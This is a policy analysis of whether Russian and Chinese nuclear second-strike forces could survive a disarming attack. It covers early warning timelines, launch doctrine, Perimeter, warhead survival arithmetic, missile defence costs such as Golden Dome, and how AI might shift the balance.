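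Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes what probably happens in Russia after an alarm. The warning system classifies the alarm as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers check it and pass it to the General Staff, though some alarms may go there automatically. The General Staff's duty officer then sets up a conference call with the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Kristensen and colleagues report that only these three are thought to have the "nuclear briefcases" used to authorise a launch, and that either the defence minister or the chief of the General Staff must cosign an order from Putin.

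The three men would first send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime the system is physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command removes that block. Because the launch order is a separate step, the preliminary command doesn't commit Russia to firing, so leaders could send it on fairly weak evidence.

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia or China, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes about 10. The table compares these flight times with a timetable for launch on warning, which is illustrative because the real figures are secret. The timetable assumes that a satellite raises the alarm after one minute, that officers need five minutes to check it and connect the leaders, and that missiles leave four minutes after the decision. It also assumes that Russia's three officials talk for at least six minutes and China's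 larger leadership group for at least ten, and that neither group decides until three minutes after radar has confirmed the attack.

| Minutes after the attacker fires | Russia, ICBM attack | Russia, submarine attack | China, ICBM attack | China, submarine attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite raises the alarm | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Leaders are on the line | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Radar confirms | 15 | 4 | 15 | 4 |
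| Leaders decide | 18 | 12 | 18 | 16 |
| Missiles leave, if they have warheads | 22 | 16 | 22 | 20 |
| Missiles leave, if mounting warheads takes an hour | – | – | 82 | 80 |
| First attacking warheads land | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

Both countries could fire with eight minutes to spare in an ICBM attack, provided that their own missiles already had warheads, but neither could fire in time if submarines launched missiles from nearby. Without satellites, radar would give the first alarm of an ICBM attack at minute 15. Russia's missiles would then leave at minute 30, just as the first warheads landed, and China's at minute 34.

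Pimpale similarly writes that submarine missiles fired from near the coast, or weapons placed in orbit, could reach inland targets in under 10 minutes, while leaders would need 15 or more to assess the attack and order a reply. But the attacker would need several hundred warheads close enough to arrive that fast. China's silo fields at Yumen and Hami are also roughly 2,000 kilometres from the sea, which adds a few minutes to the flight.

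An attacker that also used ICBMs would have a timing problem. If it fired everything at once, its submarine missiles would land about 20 minutes before its ICBMs, and the defender could use those minutes to launch. To make all the warheads land together, it would have to fire the ICBMs about 20 minutes earlier, in view of the defender's satellites.

### Russia's satellites and radars

Russia's early-warning satellite system is called Kupol, or "dome". The satellites launched so far are Tundras, the name for those in elongated orbits, according to Hendrickx's *EKS*. These orbits keep each satellite over the far north for most of the day. Russia has launched six since November 2015. *Early warning*, an overview on the website of Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project, lists four as possibly working in January 2026. Four should be enough to watch all the likely launch areas continuously, but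 reliable detection would probably take ten.

Fewer than four Tundra satellites may be working. In December 2025, orbital data seemed to show that only one still worked, because the others had stopped making the regular manoeuvres that hold them in position. Other observers replied that the four newest satellites had all begun drifting west at about the same time, which looked planned, and that their radio activity was normal. The analyst who had reported the lower count then accepted that he might have concluded too early that the satellites had failed.

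One of the four, Cosmos-2546, had already seemed dead in late 2024. But Universe Magazine's *Russian satellites may jam GPS signals over Europe* reports that in February 2026 stations in the Netherlands and Norway picked up a radio signal that researchers traced to it. They think such bursts are intentional but too short to have any real effect, according to Defense One (2026). The signal shows that the satellite has power and a working transmitter, but not that it can still detect missiles. In October, Sputnik's *Russian Aerospace Forces Create Global Space Control System* (2026) reported the Russian defence ministry's announcement that the country now has a system for watching missile approaches from orbit and by radar, but this does not prove that the satellite can detect missiles either. The coordinated drift is better evidence, and it makes four more likely than one.

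Radar matters more to Russia than satellites do. The same overview lists 11 operational Voronezh radars, the modern type, at eight sites, and a few older ones. Two of the 11 are at Armavir in southern Russia, where Ukrainian drones struck in May 2024 and appear to have damaged both. The overview still lists them as operational, but it is uncertain whether they are working again. The Voronezh at Orsk was reportedly attacked three days later, with no clear sign of damage.

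The Armavir radar faces south, so losing it would reduce Russia's warning of submarine-launched missiles from the Mediterranean or the Indian Ocean, but Russia could still see ICBMs coming over the Arctic. In the north-west, a new Voronezh radar near Olenegorsk is still under construction, according to the overview, although a 2021 satellite image showed it largely complete.

### Whether Russia would wait for the first explosion

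Russia's nuclear doctrine of November 2024 lists five situations in which the president could order the military to use nuclear weapons. One is the "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles are heading for Russia or its allies. Another is reliable data on a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that then cross the Russian border. A third is an attack on state or military infrastructure that would disrupt Russia's nuclear response.

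The 2020 version already included the ground about ballistic missiles, and Global Zero's *A Closer Look At Russia's Nuclear Doctrine* takes it as confirmation that Russia has a launch-on-warning posture. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, held a similar view earlier. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), he saw "absolutely no reason" to believe that American and Russian strategies had dropped launch on warning, and he urged the two countries' presidents to give it up and stop rehearsing it.

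Podvig is more doubtful. Soviet planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of riding out an attack and retaliating with the forces that survived. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its own territory, so radar confirmation would come late. Satellites could provide a second kind of evidence, but they would save time only if leaders were willing to act on satellite data without waiting for radar confirmation.

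In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began moving to a middle course called launch from under attack. The leaders would send the preliminary command on warning, wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and then fire while the attack was still under way. Engineers hardened the missiles so they could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. Podvig thinks Russia probably still works this way, because its geography has not changed, and that the doctrine may be worded to leave an attacker uncertain.

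The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know how the Russian military will turn the doctrine into plans. Russia doesn't treat every condition listed in the doctrine as a trigger for nuclear use. Ukraine's drone attack on Russian bomber bases in June 2025 arguably met the condition about attacks on infrastructure, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons.

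If Russia waited for the first explosions before launching, an attacker would have only a short time to destroy its silos. In the submarine attack in the table, Russian leaders might send the preliminary command at minute 8. The first warheads would explode at minute 10, the launch order would go out a minute later, and the missiles would leave at minute 15. The attacker would have five minutes to hit every silo, most of them twice. Pimpale's comparison of flight time with decision time is therefore a better argument against launch on warning than against launch from under attack.

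Soviet planners felt less need to fire early than American analysts often assumed. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If Russian leaders would accept retaliation on that scale today, they could wait before firing.

### Perimeter and Sirena-M

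Russia has also prepared for an attack that kills its leaders or cuts their communications before they can order a launch. The preliminary command also authorises a reserve command post to issue the launch order by itself if it detects nuclear explosions and loses contact with both the leadership and the General Staff. Perimeter, one of the channels that could carry such an order, uses rockets that fly over the country and transmit the launch command directly to the missiles, so the order does not have to pass through intermediate headquarters.

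Sirena-M, a version of the Yars missile without a nuclear warhead, appears to have this role. Kristensen and colleagues report that one regiment operates it and that it recently replaced the older Sirena.

In the 1980s, Soviet officials discussed a mode in which the Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, would retaliate without human involvement. They would have switched it on during a crisis and told the adversary they had done so, to deter an attack on the leadership. But the documents Podvig cites show that the idea lacked support and that the system never ran in that mode, so someone in the chain of command would still have had to judge the situation.

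Russia had never switched off the Dead Hand, although several newspapers reported in September 2026 that it had brought the system back. The reports concerned an upgrade to a deeply buried reserve command post whose unit has been on combat duty since 2017. A retired general who worked on the upgrade has written that the post can operate automatically, but the Soviet system could already do that in the 1980s.

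Perimeter protects Russia's ability to order retaliation but not the weapons themselves, so it would be useless if none of them survived. Because of Perimeter, an attacker that killed the leadership or used AI to paralyse decisions in Moscow would still have to destroy nearly everything that could receive a launch order.

### China's newer system

Sources differ on how many early-warning satellites China has, mainly because China has launched more of them. The Pentagon's latest count, cited by Kristensen and colleagues, is that China likely had five in early 2025, up from the three given in older sources. China also has large ground radars and is developing airborne sensors, though much less is public about them than about Russia's radars. With this many satellites, China can probably detect a launch, but the count doesn't show how reliably the system works or how fast a warning would reach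 the leadership.

Chinese forces have been practising for attacks that come with little warning. The Pentagon says the Rocket Force holds exercises in early warning counterstrike, the Chinese counterpart to launch on warning. In a November 2021 exercise, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual procedure was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his troops to launch from their current position. The Chinese account did not say whether the battalion's missiles were nuclear or conventional, so the exercise is weak evidence about China's nuclear plans.

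The Pentagon concludes that China intends to adopt launch on warning. It bases this on China's warning systems, its exercises and its hundreds of silos for fast-launching missiles. Kristensen and colleagues think the same evidence could equally mean that China wants insurance against a surprise attack. China might want to be able to disperse its forces and fire quickly in a crisis without planning to fire on warning alone. They add that for decades China has had missiles it would arm in a crisis and try to launch before an attack destroyed them. The warning satellites could also be meant for a future missile defence system.

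The silos are the best evidence for the Pentagon's reading. Very few would survive a well-aimed attack, so building 320 of them in the desert makes much more sense if China expects to launch the missiles before they are hit. However, no one has publicly confirmed that the missiles inside carry warheads, which is the best evidence against that reading. China may want the option of launching on warning without having decided to use it in peacetime.

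China has also promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and repeated the promise in a white paper in late 2025. In a report to a treaty conference in April 2026, it wrote that it would strike back if it "suffers a nuclear attack". This seems to mean retaliating after the first explosions, though a government could argue that an attack begins when the enemy fires. But if China launched on a false warning, it would be using nuclear weapons first. Chinese officials have said privately in the past that China reserves the right to use nuclear weapons if an enemy attacks its nuclear forces with conventional weapons.

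Designated base commanders gain authority to launch at the fourth of China's six alert stages, but they still have to wait for a formal order from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. If an attack began in peacetime, most units would be at the first stage. An attacker might hope to gain more by cutting off the leadership in Beijing than in Moscow, because China has no publicly known counterpart to Russia's Perimeter system. But the attacker couldn't rule out arrangements that China has never disclosed.

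For now, the fact that China stores warheads separately from its missiles probably matters more than any of this. The table's figure of one hour to mount them is only illustrative, but crews would need to do it in under eight minutes to fire before ICBMs landed. No plausible improvement in sensors or software could make up the difference. To fire in time, China would have to keep warheads on missiles in peacetime, or at least mount them early in a crisis.

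### What a few minutes are worth

A country can protect its silo-based missiles by hardening the silos or by becoming able to launch the missiles before an attack arrives. The next table compares these two approaches. As in the earlier silo calculations, two warheads attack each silo, and each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying it. The Russian range covers loadings from the present 334 warheads to the full 534. The Chinese column uses the 150 warheads that Kristensen and colleagues assign to the desert silos and assumes they are on the missiles.

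| Case | Russian warheads that escape, on average | Chinese warheads that escape, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles stay in their silos | 3 to 5 | 1.5 |
| The same, with silos twice as hard | 18 to 28 | 8 |
| A 10 per cent chance of launching everything in time | 36 to 58 | 16 |
| A 50 per cent chance of launching everything in time | 169 to 270 | 76 |

Even a one-in-ten chance of launching in time saves, on average, about twice as many warheads as doubling the hardness of every silo. It should also worry an attacker more than that average alone would, because the attacker would have a one-in-ten chance of facing all 334 to 534 Russian silo warheads rather than a handful. An attacker can't be sure whether Russia would launch on warning, so it has to allow for the possibility, whatever Russian leaders privately intend.

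If China's warheads are still in storage, the outcomes in the bottom two rows of its column become the same as in the first, because its silo missiles would have no warheads to deliver even if they launched in time. China must then rely on the forces that survive elsewhere, mostly mobile launchers and perhaps a submarine. If the warheads are mounted in a crisis, the same silos could become one of the stronger parts of its force.

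### How AI could affect warning

AI could help an attacker make the defender's warning information ambiguous, for example by producing more convincing false signals or planning routine military activity that gives the defender's analysts more to explain. In the ICBM timeline, eight minutes of extra doubt would use up all the time Russia has to spare, even if the attacker did not blind its warning systems. Pimpale expects deception, cyberattacks and strikes on leaders to slow retaliation in this way.

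Such an attack could backfire. Russia's doctrine treats interference with its nuclear response as a possible ground for nuclear use, and a government that lost its satellites during a crisis might conclude that missiles would soon follow. An attacker would have to confuse the defender enough to delay a decision without frightening it into an early one. The attacker also could not test beforehand how foreign leaders would react.

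The defender could use software to compare satellite and radar data, published launch notices and other intelligence within seconds. This might save several of the five minutes that the timetable allows for checking the alarm and finding the leaders. Radar still could not detect a missile until it rose above the horizon, and leaders would still need time to agree. The software would also be hard to train, because nobody has ever recorded a massive nuclear attack. It would have to learn from missile tests, space launches and simulations, and an attacker would try to make the attack look different from all of them.

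Russia has more to lose than China because hundreds of its silo-based warheads are far more useful if it can launch them quickly, and it has few satellites to check an alarm. Pimpale thinks Russia will depend on freely available foreign models several years behind the leading ones. That lag now looks overestimated, since the best open models are only months behind. But Russia would still have to adapt them to its own sensors, and it has little domestic AI industry to do the work.

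China probably has more to gain than Russia from using AI in early warning. It has a strong AI industry, and it can design the software into a warning system that is still growing. Good warning would let China expect to launch its silo-based missiles before an American strike destroyed them, so the silos would do more than absorb American warheads at great expense. Until China mounts warheads on its missiles in peacetime, though, most of that gain would come only in a crisis.

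### False alarms

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on the night of 26 September 1983, when software reported first one and then several missiles launched from the United States. The system automatically passed the alarm up the chain of command. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, judged it false because the visual picture did not confirm it, he expected an American attack to involve more than a few missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. Investigators reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting.

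Podvig thinks that people exaggerate how close this false alarm came to causing a war. Other officers would probably have recognised the error, and the leaders could have sent only the preliminary command based on the alarm. The same applies to January 1995, when a Russian radar detected a research rocket from Norway. Norway had announced the launch, but the notice apparently never reached the radar's operators.

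A posture of launching on warning would remove much of that protection. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran his combat computer in training mode during a party official's visit, without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the alarm reached every higher command centre. The warning army's headquarters cancelled it about seven minutes before the supposed impact. If missiles take four minutes to launch, a leader determined to fire on warning would have had to decide no later than three minutes after the cancellation.

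AI might have prevented the false alarms of 1983, by recognising the unusual sunlight, and 1995, by matching the rocket to Norway's launch notice. It could also make officers less likely to question an alarm. Petrov doubted the computer partly because it had been unreliable, and an officer whose software had been right for ten years would have less reason to doubt it.

China's warning system is young, as the Soviet satellite system was in 1983, nine months after it formally entered service. Chinese operators have had less time to learn to recognize its errors. Missiles whose warheads are still in storage could not be launched within minutes of a false alarm. China would give up that safeguard for every silo it armed in peacetime.

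## Warhead numbers, missile defence and what gets through

To estimate how many warheads a first strike would leave, an analyst multiplies three numbers for each kind of weapon and adds up the results:

*S* = sum of (*n* × *w* × *s*)

Here *n* is the number of weapons of that kind, *w* is the number of warheads on each, and *s* is the chance that any one weapon survives. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of each force, about 90 of Russia's 1,796 deployed strategic warheads would remain, and about 31 of China's 620. To leave fewer than ten, the attacker would have to destroy about 99.4 per cent of Russia's warheads or 98.4 per cent of China's.

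This comparison makes China look stronger than it is, because the Chinese total includes warheads in storage and the Russian one does not. The Chinese total also includes 100 warheads for the regional DF-26, 20 for bombers that can't reach the United States, and 19 for launchers not yet in service. Excluding these leaves 481 for ICBMs and submarine missiles, and 5 per cent of that is 24. In peacetime, perhaps 34 Chinese warheads are on missiles, and 5 per cent of that is fewer than two. Some stored warheads might survive in the central depot, which Kristensen and colleagues describe as a hardened site in the Qinling mountains, but China could use them only if missiles and launchers survived too.

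In a real attack, some parts of a force would do much better than others. The next table applies the formula to each part, using these assumptions:

- One per cent of missiles in silos or garrisons survive, and a sixth of the launchers in the field.
- On day-to-day alert, Russia has a fifth of its mobile launchers on patrol and two submarines at sea. China has one submarine at sea, carrying its only armed missiles.
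- On raised alert, all mobile launchers have dispersed, and Russia has 11 submarines at sea and China five.
- Each Russian submarine at sea has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, and each Chinese one 25 per cent.

The submarine figures assume an attacker far better at hunting submarines than Stefanick expects. The table leaves out bombers and assumes neither country launches before the attack lands.

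| Surviving warheads, on average | Russia, day-to-day alert | Russia, raised alert | China, day-to-day alert | China, raised alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silos | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Mobile launchers | 23 | 93 | 0 | 31 |
| Submarines | 64 | 352 | 3 | 15 |
| Total, roughly | 90 | 450 | 3 | 50 |

Russia has about three times as many deployed warheads as China has warheads of any kind. In this example, Russia has nine times as many surviving warheads as China on raised alert and 30 times as many on day-to-day alert. Some of China's 15 submarine warheads might also be out of range of the continental United States.

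### One submarine more or less

Russia's average of 90 covers a wide range of outcomes, depending on whether two submarines survive. If their fates are independent, there is a 25 per cent chance that both are lost and 26 warheads remain, a 50 per cent chance that one survives and 90 remain, and a 25 per cent chance that both survive and 154 remain. But an attacker who had learned to find one quiet submarine could probably find the other in the same way. If the two are always lost or saved together, the attacker faces either 26 warheads or 154.

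A Borei submarine has 16 missiles. Kristensen and colleagues assume that each missile now carries four warheads, to keep Russia within the New START limits, for a total of 64 per boat. With six on each missile, a boat would carry 96. An attacker who destroyed everything except one Borei would eliminate more than 96 per cent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads but still face 64. To leave fewer than ten warheads, the attacker would have to sink every submarine at sea and miss no more than three Yars launchers.

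A Type 094 has 12 missiles, probably with one warhead each, so one surviving boat would also exceed the limit of ten. The US Air Force's intelligence centre wrote in 2020 that the JL-3 could carry several warheads, but Kristensen and colleagues note that American intelligence has not said it does. If each missile carried three warheads, the boat would have 36.

Concentrating warheads on a few boats can also help the attacker. China's average of three surviving warheads on day-to-day alert reflects a 25 per cent chance that 12 survive and a 75 per cent chance that none do. If China instead had 12 armed missiles on separate launchers, each with an independent 25 per cent chance of surviving, the average would still be three, but the chance that none survived would be only about 3 per cent.

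### What a missile defence adds

A surviving warhead still needs a missile that works, and it has to get past any defences. Leakage is then

*L* = *S* × *r* × (1 − *p*)^*k*

where *r* is the share of surviving missiles that launch and fly properly, *p* is the chance that one interceptor stops a warhead, and *k* is the number of interceptors fired at each warhead. The supply of interceptors limits *k*. A first strike that halves the number of survivors therefore also doubles the number of interceptors available for each one.

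The table assumes that the attacker has 200 interceptors, each with a 60 per cent chance of success, and fires up to five at each target. It uses the survivors from the four cases above and assumes that all their missiles work. In the last column, three decoys accompany each warhead, and the defence can't tell decoys from warheads.

| Warheads fired | Warheads that get through, no decoys | Warheads that get through, three decoys each |
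|---|---|---|
| 3 (China, day-to-day alert) | almost none | almost none |
| 50 (China, raised alert) | 1 | 20 |
| 90 (Russia, day-to-day alert) | 12 | 60 |
| 450 (Russia, raised alert) | 330 | 420 |

Without decoys, this defence would stop nearly all the warheads in a Chinese retaliation with 50, but only about a quarter of those in a Russian retaliation with 450. The chance of stopping all 50 Chinese warheads would still be only about 27 per cent. Decoys would raise the number of Chinese warheads getting through from about one to 20, and AI that could reliably pick out the decoys would bring it back down to one. Against Russia, the same AI would reduce the number getting through only from 420 to 330, because the defence would still run out of interceptors.

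The example assumes that interceptors fail independently. If they all had the same flaw in their sensors or software, firing four at a warhead might be no better than firing one.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a missile defence system much larger than the one the United States has now. The system, since named Golden Dome, is meant to protect the country against every kind of missile attack, including Russian and Chinese ones. Its first aims are more modest. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the programme's head, General Michael Guetlein, said in September 2026 that it would give priority to defending against an attack by a rogue state or a surprise strike on American leaders. The first stage would connect existing systems by 2028, and the second, due by 2035, would rely on new technologies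 such as directed energy.

The most ambitious part of Golden Dome is a fleet of interceptors in orbit. These could hit a missile while its engines were still burning, before it released its warheads and decoys, so the defence would face a Borei submarine's 16 missiles instead of their 64 warheads. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests, and flight tests begin in 2027. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the command system has also passed several tests, though details are scarce.

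The programme's funding is less secure. Congress provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon asked for another $17.1 billion in one-off money for fiscal 2027. The Senate majority leader has indicated that Congress is unlikely to provide it. Senate appropriators instead proposed about $9.8 billion from the regular budget and demanded an independent cost estimate. In August, Guetlein warned that the programme could collapse if Congress did not agree on how to pay for it.

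Guetlein puts the cost of Golden Dome at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates that a system meeting Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The CBO's design has 7,800 interceptors in orbit, but they could engage only ten missiles at once because the rest would be over other parts of the Earth, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. Washington Technology's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) puts the cost of this layer at about $730 billion, or $73 billion for each of those ten missiles.

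Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute estimates that Golden Dome could cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, depending mainly on the number of space interceptors (cited in Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*). An American Physical Society panel thought stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile might take at least 1,600 of these interceptors, about twice CBO's ratio (cited in Wilkins, 2026, *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*). Most of China's ICBMs and most of Russia's use solid fuel.

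Guetlein, quoted in NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026), objects that outsiders take the cost of an old system and multiply it. This is a fair criticism, since CBO had to price its own design after the Pentagon refused its requests for briefings. But it applies only to the cost of each interceptor. Any interceptor in low orbit spends most of its time out of reach of a given launch site, so the system needs hundreds for every one it can use. Guetlein has also conceded that space interceptors may be too expensive to build.

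Pimpale expects AI to cut hardware costs tenfold, which would bring CBO's figure down to about $7 billion per missile engaged, still far more than an ICBM costs. The defence's cost disadvantage shrinks after a first strike, because it has to stop only the remaining missiles. A system able to engage ten missiles at once might be enough if damaged communications forced the surviving launchers to fire one or two at a time, but if 22 Chinese launchers fired together, more than half of their missiles would get past this layer.

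### Objections to relying on a shield

Lamb and Grego (2026), in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*, see no prospect of a defence against a major Russian or Chinese attack in the foreseeable future. They write that the United States has spent more than $500 billion on missile defence over about seven decades without showing that any system can stop even one long-range missile under the conditions of a nuclear attack. Lalwani was a little more optimistic. She told 80,000 Hours that American defences would probably work against a single ICBM but much less well against a barrage.

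Smaller attacks are a more relevant test here, and Lamb and Grego doubt that defences could handle those either. They expect that, for the next 15 years, the existing ground-based system will cope with no more than a small number of missiles carrying simple countermeasures. One of their examples is an unauthorised launch by a Russian submarine of 16 missiles with about 100 warheads. One fully loaded Borei could fire almost exactly that many after a first strike, so even a defence that could stop such a launch would fail if two Boreis survived.

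Another of their examples is North Korea, which may soon be able to fire 20 ICBMs with several warheads each. That number of missiles is close to the CSIS estimate of at most 22 surviving Chinese mobile launchers. A defence designed for North Korea could therefore be about the right size to stop what was left of China's force, even if the United States never intended that. CSIS reports that China has already condemned Golden Dome as an attempt to achieve "absolute security". Size isn't the only thing that matters, though, since China can probably build better decoys than North Korea.

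Winter-Levy pointed out in the same interview that decoys are often much cheaper than interceptors. An attacker can also fire many missiles together, send them from unexpected directions or attack the defence itself. In 2021 China tested a glide vehicle that flew about 40,000 kilometres around the world, and Kristensen and colleagues say that such a weapon would be hard to track and intercept. Other weapons, such as Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo or a smuggled bomb, would avoid missile defences altogether.

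AI might also help the defence by finding materials for lighter, more agile interceptors. But Winter-Levy noted that missile defences take years to build. Russia or China would see the interceptors going into orbit and could add decoys or missiles in the meantime. Better software for existing interceptors could arrive with much less warning, although it couldn't increase their number.

### The attacker's supply of warheads

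The attacker also has a limited number of warheads. ExchangeMonitor's *Russia maintains largest nuclear weapons stockpile, report says* (2026) puts the number of deployed US warheads at about 1,770, and any that the United States uses against one rival are unavailable against the other.

The next table adds up the warheads needed to attack silos and mobile launchers. It counts two warheads for each silo and each garrison. For each dispersed launcher, it uses the minimums given earlier, which are three warheads with continuous tracking and nine with sightings 15 minutes old. It leaves out submarine bases, airfields and command posts.

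| Attacking warheads needed | Russia | China | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers in garrison | 296 | 710 | 1,006 |
| Launchers dispersed, continuous tracking | 846 | 1,082 | 1,928 |
| Launchers dispersed, sightings 15 minutes old | 2,034 | 1,874 | 3,908 |

The United States has enough deployed warheads to attack both Russia's and China's land-based missiles while the launchers are in garrison. Once the launchers have dispersed, it doesn't have enough to attack both countries' missiles, even if it tracks the launchers continuously. If its sightings are slightly out of date, it doesn't have enough for either country's missiles.

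If the United States held half its deployed warheads in reserve against Russia, as CSIS assumes, it would have about 885 for China, enough to target the silos and garrisons but not the silos and dispersed launchers. If it instead held half back for China, an attack on Russia with continuous tracking would need 846 warheads, just under the number available. So although Russia's force is larger, destroying its land-based missiles could take fewer warheads than destroying China's. Russia's submarines would remain, and they are the main reason attacking Russia is harder.

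Better tracking saves warheads only on mobile launchers. China's 343 silos account for 686 of the warheads in every row of the table.

If the United States gave up the reserve and used 1,082 warheads on China, it would have about 690 left on deployed forces, compared with Russia's 1,796. Russia would still have good reason not to attack, because 690 warheads could destroy it as a functioning country. But the United States could no longer threaten most of Russia's forces, and an American president would have to decide whether disarming China was worth losing that ability.

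With New START gone, however, the United States could load more warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Korda's organisation, the Federation of American Scientists, estimates the whole American stockpile at 3,700 warheads. Loading more of them would take time, and its rivals might notice.

### Upload in Russia and growth in China

Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia could in theory increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 per cent now that New START has lapsed. That figure comes from a 2023 article by two of them, but their 2026 table lists about 810 strategic warheads in storage, enough for an increase of only 45 per cent.

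About 386 of the 810 warheads are for bombers, which Russia could arm within hours or days. Another 224 would raise the load on Borei submarines from four warheads per missile to six, which could take months. The last 200 would fill the SS-18 ICBMs. Changing the loading of every ICBM could take several years.

Some of these additions would contribute more to a second strike than others. In the first example above, with two submarines at sea, full loading would raise the average number of surviving submarine warheads from 64 to as much as 96, without giving the attacker any new targets to find. The 200 extra warheads on the SS-18s would add only about two surviving warheads unless Russia launched the missiles before the attack landed.

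Russia says it will stay within New START's limits for now. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe them for a year after the treaty expired and to reconsider in 2027, but the United States rejected the offer and called the treaty a "bad deal".

China's stockpile is growing more slowly than before. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it grew from about 600 warheads to 620 during 2025. The Pentagon still expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. To reach that number by the beginning of 2030, it would have to grow by about 95 a year, close to the pace of the early 2020s. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply based its forecast on that earlier pace continuing. The Pentagon has not included an older projection of 1,500 by 2035 in its reports since 2022.

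China has already produced 150 warheads for its 320 desert silos. Filling them all at one warhead each would take about 170 more and bring the stockpile to roughly 790, still short of 1,000. The rest would have to be for missiles that carry several warheads, more submarines or more regional weapons. By some estimates, two new reactors at Xiapu could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, but China says they are for civilian use. Korda reports that the Pentagon thought the first reactor was probably still in testing in 2025.

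Where China puts its new warheads matters more than whether its stockpile reaches 1,000. Under the assumptions above, putting 170 more warheads in silos would add about two surviving warheads to a retaliation on raised alert, while putting them on dispersed mobile launchers would add about 28. Forecasts that use stockpile size to measure security would not capture this difference.

### How many warheads are enough to deter

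The limit of ten used earlier is arbitrary. Winter-Levy thinks even one submarine that escaped the attack would probably deny the attacker any meaningful victory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes China's strategy as "assured retaliation", which requires China's forces to survive a first strike and retaliate, but not to match the size of the attacker's arsenal.

An attacker unwilling to lose even one city would need far fewer than ten warheads to survive. If warheads get through independently of one another, the chance that none does is about e^(−*L*), where *L* is the average number that get through. If the average is one, this chance is 37 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the average has to be about 0.1. To achieve that without missile defences, the attacker would have to destroy 99.994 per cent of Russia's deployed strategic warheads or 99.98 per cent of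 China's stockpile.

A president would also have to believe the estimate. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question an AI system's claim to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Nobody could test the whole attack beforehand, and missing one submarine would change the result completely. This doubt may deter an attacker even when the number of warheads expected to get through is close to zero.

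In a war, the attacker might accept more risk. CSIS says a state would consider strikes meant to limit damage only in extreme circumstances. A president convinced that China was about to launch might rather face 50 warheads than 481, although those 50 would be more than enough to deter an attack in peacetime. A strike on Russia would gain less, because about 450 warheads would survive if Russian forces were on raised alert, and those would be enough to destroy the United States as a functioning country.

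## Which country could repair its deterrent in time

An attacker would need time to build thousands of satellites, drones and interceptors, and its rival would be changing its own forces in the meantime. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that nuclear deterrence survived earlier inventions because they arrived slowly. If the United States had finished an ICBM in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been tempted to strike before the Soviets could diversify their forces.

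A country's erosion date therefore depends on how fast it can respond as well as on what it has today. Take the average numbers of surviving warheads on raised alert from the earlier example, about 450 for Russia and 50 for China. Suppose the attacker's progress halves both numbers every two years, while the defender's own measures raise them by a share *g* each year. After *t* years the number of survivors is

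*S*(*t*) = *S*(0) × (1 + *g*)^*t* × 0.5^(*t*/2)

The table shows how long it takes to fall below ten.

| Yearly gain from the defender's measures | Russia | China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 years | 5 years |
| 10 per cent | 15 years | 6 years |
| 20 per cent | 23 years | 10 years |
| 30 per cent | 45 years | 19 years |

If neither country responds, Russia's deterrent lasts about six years longer than China's. But China's lasts longer if China improves its deterrent by 30 per cent a year and Russia manages only 10. A country that improves by more than 41 per cent a year gains faster than the attacker, so its deterrent never fails.

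These rates are invented but not absurd. China's stockpile grew by more than 20 per cent a year in the early 2020s, though by only about 3 per cent in 2025. Most of the warheads added recently were for silos, where few would survive an attack, so the number of survivable warheads grew more slowly than the stockpile.

The defender also has to notice the threat before it can respond. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise orbital weapons as something harmless, such as a space data centre. Better software for existing sensors would be even harder to detect.

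### Two forecasts that favour China

According to the forum post, an American lead in AI would probably not be enough to disarm China, despite China's smaller and less developed force, because China has its own AI industry. It could use AI to automate its factories and develop new weapons, which would keep the attacker unsure of success and so give China time for more improvements. Russia, according to the post, has "approximately zero ability to compete in AI", so time would help it little unless another country supplied it with chips and models.

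Pimpale thinks only the United States and China could attempt a disarming strike and considers Russia only as a potential target. He puts the American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. A slower AI race would favour China, which has more industrial capacity for making chips and powering data centres. A smaller lead would make a strike harder. He expects an attacker that is far ahead of its rival to need two to five years, and to answer each countermeasure faster than the defender can devise the next.

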